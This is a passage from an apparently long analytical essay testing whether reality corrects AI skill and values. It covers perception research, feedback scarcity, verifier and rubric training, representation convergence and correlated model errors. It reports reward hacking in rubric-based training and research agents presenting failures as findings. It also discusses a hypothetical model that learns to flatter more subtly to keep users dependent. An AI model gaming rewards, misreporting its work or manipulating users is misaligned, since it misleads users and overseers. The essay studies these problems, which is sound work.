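None of these requirements concerns whether the goal is good. In the first section's other example, a model wanted to make people psychologically dependent on it. Its plan also fails if a user gets tired of its flattery and leaves. The model can look for the fault in the same way and may conclude that it should flatter more subtly.

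### Useful beliefs and true ones

This argument assumes that agents succeed by having accurate beliefs about the world. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, and his colleagues argue that, at least in perception, natural selection favours usefulness over truth. They compare the senses to a computer's desktop, where a folder icon helps the user find a file but looks nothing like what is on the disk.

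*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues) compares two strategies. A "Truth" animal works out the most probable state of each territory it sees and picks the territory whose most probable state has the highest payoff. A "Fitness-only" animal picks the territory with the highest average payoff over all the states it might be in. Suppose one pond is 60% likely to be worth 5 points and 40% likely to be worth nothing, and another is worth 4 points for certain. The Truth animal chooses the first pond and gets 3 points on average, while the Fitness-only animal chooses the second and gets 4.

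This is weaker evidence against true beliefs than the title suggests. Both animals use Bayes' rule to calculate the same probabilities, and the Truth animal loses because it then ignores all but the most likely state. An agent that follows Good's reasoning, using accurate probabilities and choosing by expected value, plays the Fitness-only strategy.

Hoffman has a better argument about which differences an animal can perceive at all. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, explain it with a frog that lays its eggs in brackish water. In a simplified version with three kinds of pool, the payoffs are:

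| Pool | Eggs hatch | Fly larvae to eat |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | No | Many |
| Brackish | Yes | Few |
| Very salty | No | Few |

A frog that only lays eggs gains nothing by telling fresh water from very salty water, since both are bad. If its senses can register only a few differences, it does better to use them to tell better water from worse. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* generalizes the point with proofs that, if every possible payoff function counts equally, almost none preserves the structure of the world, such as the order from less salt to more. The equal weighting is open to challenge, though the paper argues that critics would have to explain why natural selection favours a different weighting.

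Berke and colleagues reply that frogs also eat, and a frog that needs both eggs and larvae has to tell all three pools apart if its senses work the same way whichever it is after. In their evolutionary simulations, the difference between useful and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent goals grew. Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* proves that if one fixed way of encoding the world has to serve many tasks, the best encoding keeps the distinctions those tasks need. With a single task, Hoffman's result still holds.

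General-purpose AI systems are closer to the frog with many needs. They use the same parameters for every task, although a prompt can change how a model processes what follows, so the condition that the encoding is fixed holds only roughly. The reply is also limited because, on Dalla Riva's account, a distinction that no task rewards can disappear without hurting performance. When there is too little room for all the useful distinctions, the best encoding keeps those that matter most across the tasks. A bird of prey should see movement finely and the texture of still objects poorly. Likewise, a system that earned most of its reward by writing programs would face more pressure to represent the programs accurately than to represent the people who asked for them accurately.

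## Where the world's feedback on skill is sparse, late or unverifiable

When a system writes a program, a computer can run it and show within seconds whether it works. Much of the work that people would like capable AI to do has no such check. An AI that advises a company on which rivals to buy may see only one purchase a year, and each takes years to pay off. If profits rise, the cause may be the purchase, a strong economy, a new chief executive or some mix of these. There may not even be an agreed test of success, since shareholders who gained from the purchase and staff who lost their jobs will judge it differently.

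The argument's second premise is that contact with the world steadily pushes almost any learner towards the right answers. These four defects all weaken that pressure, and each needs a different remedy.

### What few and late outcomes cost

Suppose the adviser finds a new method that succeeds 52% of the time, where the old one succeeded 50% of the time. After n independent decisions, the observed success rate will typically differ from the true rate by about 0.5/√n, which statisticians call the standard error. By a common convention, a tester concludes that the rate has changed only if the observed figure is at least 1.96 standard errors away from 50%, which keeps false alarms to 5%. To detect a real change 80% of the time, the tester needs the true gap to be 0.84 standard errors wider than that, or 2.8 in all:

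0.02 = 2.8 × 0.5/√n

n = 70² = 4,900

Larger improvements show up sooner:

| True success rate | Decisions needed (approx.) | At one an hour | At one a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 204 days | 1,225 years |
| 55% | 780 | 33 days | 195 years |
| 60% | 194 | 8 days | 48 years |
| 70% | 47 | 2 days | 12 years |

A Bayesian learner that starts with even odds between success rates of 50% and 52% will also typically need many decisions, about 5,750, to favour the right rate by 100 to 1. Both calculations assume that the learner sees only success or failure. It would learn more from each decision if it also saw how much money a purchase made or which part of a plan went wrong.

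Unlike a human adviser, an AI can also run many copies of itself. If 4,900 copies each advised a different company, they could make the necessary decisions in one quarter. They would still have to wait for the results, and the results would have to be independent. A recession would hurt many of them at once. If the results of any two copies had a correlation of only 0.001, the standard error could not fall below 1.6 percentage points with any number of copies, which is too large to detect a gap of 2 points. Giving half the copies the old method would cancel much of this shared error, but companies are more likely to accept such a split for discount offers than for mergers.

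Simulation can remove several of these problems at once. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes simulated small businesses that researchers can reset to a chosen morning. An agent continues from that morning several times with the same history and the same random events ahead, so differences in the results come from its decisions. When the researchers added advice about wholesalers and formulas that correct for sold-out stock to the agent's instructions, the share of runs in which it beat a reference run rose from 8.3% to 37.5%. However, a simulator corrects an agent only about the simulated world, and nobody can rewind a real company to find out where the two differ.

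Developers can also wait for outcomes. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model forecasts real events and receives its reward once the outcome is known, and the paper reports substantial gains in accuracy and calibration (how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies). *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live version, which assigns the reward on the date each question is due to be settled. *AlphaBet* (2026) reports further gains from using one outcome to score forecasts made on several earlier dates. This provides more feedback from each event but doesn't create more events, and one surprising election result gives all the earlier forecasts of it bad scores.

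### Human professions in which practice builds skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition, since Kahneman was known for research on errors of intuition and Klein for research on the skill of firefighters and other experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they reported that they mostly agreed. They argued that people develop reliable intuition only where the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues, and where they can learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

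James Shanteau's 1992 review of professions found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, because people can be expert at one part of a job and not at another. An auditor may be good at judging unpaid bills but bad at judging signs of fraud. Professionals may also get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and almost none on long-term ones. Practice then makes them more confident about both, though confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

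Experience sometimes teaches the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue without washing his hands, and so infected the patients himself. Because his predictions came true, there were no prediction errors to correct his mistaken explanation.

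An AI might learn from signals that are too weak for people to learn from. Kahneman and Klein report an analysis of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgements with those of formulas or other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65. Formulas are good at applying weak cues consistently, and an AI should share that advantage. But building a good formula requires a reliable way of measuring success, a body of similar cases, and circumstances that are unlikely to change, and the adviser on company purchases has none of these.

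### Judging ideas by experiment and by sense

People have still made progress without quick checks, as mathematicians did for centuries before software could check a proof. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes explains how by dividing progress into generating ideas, selecting the better ones, and building on them. Selection can rely on new evidence from outside, as natural selection does. It can also rely on what he calls discernment, an internal sense of whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with what one already knows.

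Most human progress uses both evidence and discernment. Byrnes compares evidence to fuel and discernment to "the engine and steering wheel", because scientists use discernment to decide which experiments are worth doing and what their results mean. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, needed little discernment because the rules determined who had won. Proof-checking software similarly determines whether a proof in formal mathematics is correct. Byrnes points out that there is no such check for law, macroeconomics, military strategy or running a business.

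Byrnes imagines a cynic replying that these are the fields that have made no progress for fifty years, except where armies lose wars or companies go bankrupt. He finds "a kernel of truth" in this but thinks it much too strong. He answers that some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, and that discernment can improve without outside answers, as when people who think about mathematics for years get better at recognizing promising ideas.

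Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because other mathematicians can check a proof line by line and find the mistake. A theory of military strategy can become more elegant for decades without anyone being able to check it that way. The stockbrokers and clinical psychologists in Shanteau's review had plenty of practice and still performed poorly. A system that relies on discernment alone corrects its ideas by a standard it already holds. This matches the argument's description of a system reflecting on its own values, so the claimed difference between capabilities and values becomes much smaller for skills that depend on discernment alone.

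The remaining difference depends on whether good judgment about what is true or what works carries over from fields where the world has tested it. If it does, a model could learn that judgment from mathematics and code and use it in law.

### How far training with verifiers carries over

A verifier is a procedure that scores an output, such as a program that compares an answer with the known solution. Developers have a model attempt many problems and use the scores as rewards, adjusting the model so that answers that pass become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that such rewards are powerful where an outside check exists but usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

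Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured how far the gains spread. They started from the same small language model each time and trained it on 5,000 prompts, changing only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. Some runs used mathematics problems and a verifier. Others used ordinary chat requests and a reward model, which never saw a correct answer. The table gives the results in percentages:

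| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with a verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics improved programming about as much as training on chat did, but it improved conversation less. More checkable questions didn't close the gap, since another model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 65.0 on conversation. These models are small, and a different language model judged the conversations, so the last column measures that judge's preferences rather than truth.

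The chat model's mathematics improved almost as much even though nobody gave it any mathematics answers, which supports Bushnaq's point that even badly aimed training can improve skill. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned to recognize correct reasoning to some extent.

General ability carries over to law, but unevenly. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that recent general-purpose models do fairly well on legal benchmarks and mostly beat specialized legal models built on older systems. They are weaker on tasks that require precise legal knowledge. On one such measure, the best general model scored 0.644, against 0.689 for a model the researchers had trained for legal work.

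Checking only the final answer also seems to teach less in law than in mathematics. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) rewarded one model only for correctly predicting a court's final order and another for the quality of its reasoning. The second model predicted the orders more accurately, even though the first had trained on that task. This is probably because a model can often guess a court's order from bad reasoning but can seldom guess the answer to a long calculation. People can also dispute which legal answers are correct, and *PoliLegalLM* (2026) warns that rewarding correct answers may pass on the biases of imperfect judgements about correctness.

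*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in medicine. Whether a prescription is right may depend on whether someone first checked the patient's kidney function, allergies and other drugs. If the reward is for the right prescription, a model that skips these checks and gets lucky earns as much as one that makes them, but will eventually hurt a patient.

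### Training against a rubric

When no program can check an answer, developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Another model judges which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A medical rubric might give points for mentioning a side effect or advising the patient to see a doctor.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions, using another model to judge the answers against rubrics. To detect reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage, they had three stronger models judge the same answers against the same rubrics. With a weak training judge, rewards rose sharply, but the stronger judges' scores rose much less. The researchers also examined the criteria for which the training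 judge had just begun to give credit. In medicine, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% by the end. With a better training judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

A better judge didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics left things out. When the stronger models judged medical answers by the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged the same answers without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also longer, less relevant and less factually correct. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, because those are much easier to list than all the ways an answer can mislead. The stronger judges are also models and may share blind spots, and the researchers trained only one model in each condition. Still,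 the badly aimed training made the model's answers less factually correct, which counts against Bushnaq's optimism about such training.

Gaming can be harder to see than this. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe models that exploit a judge's hidden biases in ways that are hard to separate. They built known biases into a judge to observe when the gaming began.

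### Success on checkable tasks and rejected research papers

AI agents already do well at research tasks that a program can score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in which agents beat human experts at finding better ways to train a small language model and at using weaker models to train stronger ones.

Kirgis and colleagues themselves tested something much harder to check. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers on a conference scale from 1 to 6.

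The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1. The graders thought the agents' opening ideas were reasonable and much like what they had first come up with themselves. But the agents dropped those ideas after tests on small or artificial datasets, ignoring the sample-size problem above, and then wrote up their failures as if they were findings. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

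The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. In Byrnes's terms, they could generate ideas and had some help in selecting them, but could not build on the results. Kirgis and colleagues think that a verifier able to judge research reliably could lead to quick progress through training. They can't tell whether their AI reviewers are that reliable, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have got both right.

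Human reviewers are also an inconsistent check. Kirgis and colleagues cite two trials in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and the team discloses that some of its core members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Rerunning one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, but it plans follow-up experiments with newer models and more papers. The results so far are better evidence that research skill lags behind skill at checkable tasks than that the gap will last.

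### Whether gaming will hold capabilities back

Some people find it reassuring that models game verifiers. If models learn to pass the check instead of doing the work, developers can't make them good at medicine or research without first learning to specify what they want. Alignment has the same problem, so capabilities could not get far ahead of it.

The rubric results support the first half of this. But better judges do reduce gaming, and researchers are working on the rubrics too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out random criteria during training so that the rubric keeps changing, and *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training begins.

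Developers can also reward results instead of appearances. A homeowner who knows nothing about roofing can wait through a rainy winter to see whether the roof leaks before paying the builder. But rewards then become rare and late, as in the table of quarterly decisions, so this works only for systems that can learn a lot from each one. If a person has to inspect every job, automation also becomes less useful. Rewarding results would catch some bad conduct as well as bad work, such as a builder stealing from the house, but only if the homeowner eventually notices.

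Gaming may therefore slow progress in fields where work is hard to check, and solving it there might help with alignment. This slowdown is much less reassuring about fields with good checks, where systems can become very capable while gaming remains unsolved elsewhere.

### Which skills the argument covers

The claim that reality corrects skill is strongest for programming, formal mathematics, games and controlling machines, where outcomes are plentiful, quick and easy to check. It is also strong for breaking into computers, since an intruder finds out at once whether a password works. In medicine, law and everyday business, the claim holds for some tasks but not others, as it does for Shanteau's nurses and auditors. In long-range forecasting, grand strategy and choosing research problems, feedback comes so slowly that a system will depend mostly on its own judgment and what carries over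 from other training.

A single job can require some skills that get quick feedback and others that don't. The model in the first section whose goal was to make people depend on it can check by the next day whether a user has come back. A model whose goal was for its users' lives to go well might wait years for evidence, and many things besides its help would have affected the outcome. Experience would therefore improve the skill of keeping users much faster than the skill of helping them.

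Alignment research also gets poor feedback. One question that Byrnes says no outside judge can settle is how to build and deploy advanced AI so that the future goes well. If AI agents remain better at engineering than at research judgement, they could make AI systems more capable well before they could help find out what those systems value.

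## Whether separately trained models come to represent the world alike

The theorems about prediction errors describe idealized learners, and they mostly guarantee agreement on forecasts, not explanations. With real neural networks, researchers can give two models the same inputs and compare the resulting patterns of internal numbers, called representations. If models with different designs and training data developed the same representations, that would support the argument's first premise, that questions about the world have roughly one best set of answers.

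### How to compare two models

A model turns each photo or sentence into a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, which works like the coordinates of a point in space. Researchers compare two models by how each arranges the same items. Comparing the lists number by number wouldn't work, because they may differ in length and the fifth number in one has nothing to do with the fifth in the other.

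Suppose three models each encode four photos with just two numbers per photo:

| Photo | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (−3, 1) | (−4, 3) | (−1, 3) |
| Dog | (−3, −1) | (−4, −3) | (−1, −3) |
| Car | (3, 1) | (4, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Bus | (3, −1) | (4, −3) | (1, −3) |

In each model, the photos are at the corners of a rectangle. Models A and B put the two animals close together and the two vehicles close together. Model C puts the cat next to the car, perhaps because both are grey.

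One common measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each photo, the researcher lists the k closest photos in each model, finds the share that appears in both lists, and averages these shares over all the photos. With k = 1, the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog in both A and B, and the other three photos also have the same nearest neighbours in both models, so A and B score 1. In C, the cat's nearest neighbour is the car, and the other three photos also have different nearest neighbours than in A, so A and C score 0.

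Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes every pair of items into account. The researcher first shifts each model's points so that their average is zero, which is already true here. Then, for each pair of photos, she multiplies their first numbers together, multiplies their second numbers together and adds the results. In Model A, the cat gives 10 with itself, 8 with the dog, −8 with the car and −10 with the bus. In Model B, the same four figures are 25, 7, −7 and −25. If K and L stand for the two complete tables of such products, then

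CKA = Σ KL / √(Σ K² × Σ L²)

where each sum runs over all pairs. Every photo's row contains the same four figures in a different order, so the cat's row is enough:

(250 + 56 + 56 + 250) / √(328 × 1,348) ≈ 0.92

The CKA score is below 1 because Model B puts the dog much further from the cat, relative to the vehicles, than Model A does. The nearest-neighbour score doesn't measure this difference. For A and C, CKA is about 0.22 even though the two models share no nearest neighbours.

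Both measures need to be compared with chance. Randomly shuffling Model B's four labels would give an average neighbour score with A of one third and an average CKA of 0.50. One shuffle in three would give a perfect neighbour score, and one in six would give a CKA of 0.92 again. So with only four photos, neither result is good evidence that A and B have anything in common.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

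*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks trained in different ways on different data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models increasingly recover the reality that casts them.

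"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photos by measuring how much they agreed on which ten other photos were most similar to each one. It also tested each model on 19 image tasks. Models that did well on more of the tasks had representations more similar to one another than the weaker models did.

Huh and colleagues then compared how vision models represent 1,024 images from Wikipedia with how language models represent the images' captions. A network processes its input in successive stages, called layers, and each layer has its own representation, so they tried every pair of layers and kept the best score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images. However, the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, which means that on average fewer than two of an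 image's ten nearest neighbours were also among its caption's ten nearest. That overlap is small but well above the 0.1 of a neighbour expected by chance. They leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a major difference.

They offer several reasons to expect convergence. A model that has to do many tasks has fewer ways of doing them all. A larger model is more likely to find the best solution if there is one, and deep networks tend to favour simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealized world made up of separate events, which each model observes through its own sense. The learner's task is to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random. The best such learner gives each pair a similarity equal, up to a constant, to its pointwise mutual information:

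PMI(a, b) = ln [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

If lightning and thunder occur together four times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is ln 4, about 1.39. A learner that sees the flashes and one that reads reports of them would get the same figure, because how often the events coincide does not depend on how a learner observes them.

The proof requires every event to correspond to exactly one observation, with no information lost. Huh and colleagues point out that real images and sentences don't meet this condition. It is hard to express "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a photo, and a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. When they used more detailed captions, the similarity scores rose. They also warn that specialized systems may do better with shortcuts than with a general model of reality, and that models may resemble each other partly because researchers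 have similar tastes and use similar hardware.

The choice of measure also matters. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports only a very weak trend with CKA, the first measure tried. It switches to comparing nearest neighbours because it may not matter exactly how far apart a model puts unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That is reasonable, but it narrows the claim, because agreement about which things are most alike is weaker than agreement about how everything relates to everything else.

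### Corrected measures and larger tests

The shuffling problem in the four-photo example also affects real models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the chance level of CKA rises as representations get longer relative to the number of items. Larger models usually have longer representations. They also tend to have more layers, and the best score among more pairs of layers is more likely to be high by chance. Two large models can therefore look more alike than two small ones even if the large ones have nothing in common.

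To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions at least 200 times and recorded the best score over all layers each time. They took the level τ that only about 5% of shuffles exceeded and rescaled the real score to (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if it was below τ. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For a version of CKA designed to remove chance bias, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01, and for the neighbour score it hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. All 204 pairs were still more alike than chance, but little evidence remained that their overall arrangements grow more alike with ability. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that models converge on which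 things are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

Even the neighbour result depends on the size of the collection. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a photo of a car may have only a few other cars as possible neighbours. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions that name the same make of car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million and still compared ten neighbours. The score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed about as similar as before. The researchers also found that the rise in similarity with language ability levelled off in recent models. They concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the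 details within them differently, and that richer captions did not close the gap.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (October 2026) argue that these disagreements arise largely because the studies require different degrees of agreement. The ten nearest items out of 15 million are much closer to a given item than the ten nearest out of 1,024, so the larger test compares much finer distinctions. Like Koepke and colleagues, they found that scores stay fairly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection. They also challenge the calibration. For one family of language models, correcting the best score over all layers turned a positive trend in CKA with size (0.68) into a strongly negative one (−0.85), and they could predict the fall from each model's features without comparing models. When they fixed the layer in advance, the corrected trend kept its direction.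 They conclude that whether models' overall arrangements are converging remains an open question.

The results also depend on the items used for the comparison. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that the similarity of two vision models can change from one set of images to another, and that the size of the change depends heavily on the models' training objectives. All of these results fit the claim that vision and language models share broad categories. A stronger claim depends on which measure of similarity is used, and researchers still dispute that choice.

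### Translation without a dictionary

Another way to test for shared structure is to translate one model's representations into another's. Someone with two unlabeled maps of the same country, drawn at different scales and orientations, could still match them if the coastlines had the same shape. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of matching with models that turn passages of text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. They trained their translator, vec2vec, on a million passages encoded by one model and a million different passages encoded by another, so it never saw the same passage in both forms.

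The training rewarded translations that resembled the second model's own output, that returned to the starting point when translated back, and that preserved the similarities between passages. To test the method, Jha and colleagues encoded new passages and checked whether each translation was closer to the second model's encoding of the same passage than to its encodings of 8,191 others. When the two models were built on different underlying networks, this was true for 82% to 100% of passages, compared with none without translation.

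This is stronger evidence of a shared overall arrangement than a neighbour score, because the translator had to match the regions of the two maps from their shape alone. The translators had trained on search questions and Wikipedia passages, but they also worked on tweets. Accuracy between such models was at least 80% in all but one case, though with only 800 tweets to choose from. For medical records, which are much further from the training data, accuracy ranged from 1% to 60%. For CLIP, a model trained partly on images, it ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. Their hypothesis covers only models with the same kind of data and the same training objective. The models they compared all had to place similar texts close together, so the experiment doesn't show that learners with very different experiences would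 converge.

### Shared data and shared designs

Models might resemble each other because they have all learned about the same world, or because their developers trained them on much of the same data. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the training sets of large models often overlap because developers collect text and images from the internet. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) accepts that fully independent training data is unattainable at this scale, and that separating the effect of shared data from that of a shared world remains an open problem. It suggests comparing vision models with language models, since their data hardly overlap directly. That helps, but people choose which photos to publish as well as what to write about, so both kinds of model learn mostly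 about the things people choose to record.

Models may also resemble each other because they share a design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity score (CKA) of 0.864 between language models with random, untrained parameters and 0.612 between trained ones. It concludes that much of the similarity comes from the common design, and that training moves models apart. These figures may not be reliable, though, because Gröger and colleagues found that CKA scores are inflated for unrelated random networks that process the same inputs. Using another measure, *Displacement Geometry* found almost no similarity between untrained models.

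Training models on the same data doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compared language models that started from different random parameters. Their predictions came to agree on frequent words and on grammatical ones such as "the". On other words, they sometimes agreed less after training than before it, when each model gave every word roughly the same probability. This fits the earlier point that training corrects errors in proportion to how often they matter.

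Philosophers also object that two models with perfect scores could still represent different things. Suppose that in a set of photos every dog is on a lead and nothing else is. Two models could arrange these photos identically even though one has learned to recognize dogs and the other leads. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls this ambiguity the disjunction problem and argues that measures based on correlation cannot resolve it. Adding photos of dogs without leads could resolve it in this example.

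### Models that make the same mistakes

Wrong answers help distinguish the two explanations, because contact with the world may explain why models agree on right answers but is a poor explanation for why they give the same wrong one.

Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They used two sets of multiple-choice results:

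| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more on their mistakes. Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors and still found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more on their mistakes. They report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

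Random guessing is a low standard, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, often by the question writer's design. A strong model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining mistakes may be mostly on questions with one very tempting wrong answer. Two strong models could then agree on mistakes without sharing any training data. The answer key may also be wrong, so a "wrong" answer that every model gives is worth checking. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, including one for which all 37 chose the same answer and six more for which 36 did.

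Even so, the practical effects are large. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about the Colombian legal system. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Kim and colleagues found that a model used to mark other models' answers overrates weaker models because it accepts mistakes it would also make. They also simulated job markets in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each chose a model at random to judge applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' judgements had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

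One likely cause of convergence between models is that they learn mainly from text, including its mistakes. If most of what people have written about a point of law is wrong, competing models will all learn the wrong version. Convergence is therefore weak evidence that the models are right, and weakest in subjects where feedback from the world is rare.

### What convergence would show

The first premise, about capabilities, requires only that models become competent, whatever their internal representations. Koepke and colleagues cite work in which models behave alike although their representations differ, just as two learners in the earlier section made identical forecasts from different theories about the coin. Failures to find full convergence therefore weaken the premise only a little, while clear convergence on accurate representations would strengthen it. The shared mistakes weaken it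 more, because they show that a whole generation of models can stay wrong together when nothing forces a correction.

We could infer much less about models' values from convergence, because a system can represent something accurately without pursuing it. Human writing is full of discussion about what people want and what they think is fair, so models that converged on human categories would probably also represent the concept of human values in similar ways. Developers might then be able to aim training at that existing concept. Later sections discuss whether models that know human values also act on them, and whether models' stated preferences converge.

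Suppose two robots both use Model A's representations of the four photos. Each robot multiplies a photo's first number by a weight and goes to whatever scores highest. The first robot's weight is 1, so it goes to the vehicles. The second robot's weight is −1, so it goes to the animals. Their representations are identical, so their neighbour score and CKA are exactly 1, even though the robots always choose differently. Both measures describe how a model arranges the options, but neither shows which option the system picks.

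In real networks, goals can affect representations. A robot that only ever sought vehicles could lose the ability to tell cats from dogs without doing any worse at its goal. But a robot that only ever avoided vehicles could lose the same ability. Finding that a robot could not tell cats from dogs would therefore show that the difference had not mattered to its goal, but not whether it sought vehicles or avoided them.

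## Why evidence about the world leaves values undetermined

Tom and Ruth play separate betting games, each against one opponent, with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. On every toss the player picks a side and the opponent gets the other. Tom wants to win, so he picks heads. Ruth is playing against her young grandson and wants him to win, so she picks tails. Both forecast heads at 70%, which is the best possible forecast. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, Tom has won 700 times, Ruth has lost 700 times, and both have the result they wanted.

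Sam also picks tails, but he wants to win and thinks the coin lands heads only 30% of the time. If his prior is Beta(3, 7), then 7 heads in 10 tosses raise his estimate to 50%, and 14 in 20 raise it to 57%, so he switches to heads. Nobody watching their first bets could tell Sam from Ruth. The tosses correct Sam's bet because it was based on a mistaken belief about the coin, but they give Ruth no reason to change hers.

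Experience can still change what Ruth does. If she notices that the boy gets bored with easy wins, she may start picking heads now and then. She will have learned something about what he enjoys and will act on it because she cares about that, but nothing she observes about him settles whether she should care.

### Coherent preferences with any content

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary separately. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, and "final goal" to mean something an agent wants for its own sake. The two robots in the previous section, for example, arranged the photos identically but went to opposite ones. Planning can also serve opposite goals. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score that a chess program gives each position, the same search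 will look for the quickest way to get checkmated. The thesis has exceptions, since a very simple system can't hold a complicated goal, and a system whose goal is to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long. Some philosophers also think there are moral truths that a good enough reasoner would discover and act on, which a later section considers.

Good reasoning does put some limits on preferences. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent choosing between lotteries, such as a 60% chance of a car and a 40% chance of a goat. They assumed that the agent can rank any two lotteries and never ranks them in a circle. They also assumed that no outcome is so good or bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else, and that adding the same third possibility to both options never reverses a preference. They proved that such an agent behaves as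 if it gave each outcome s a number u(s) and always chose the lottery with the highest

Σₛ P(s) u(s)

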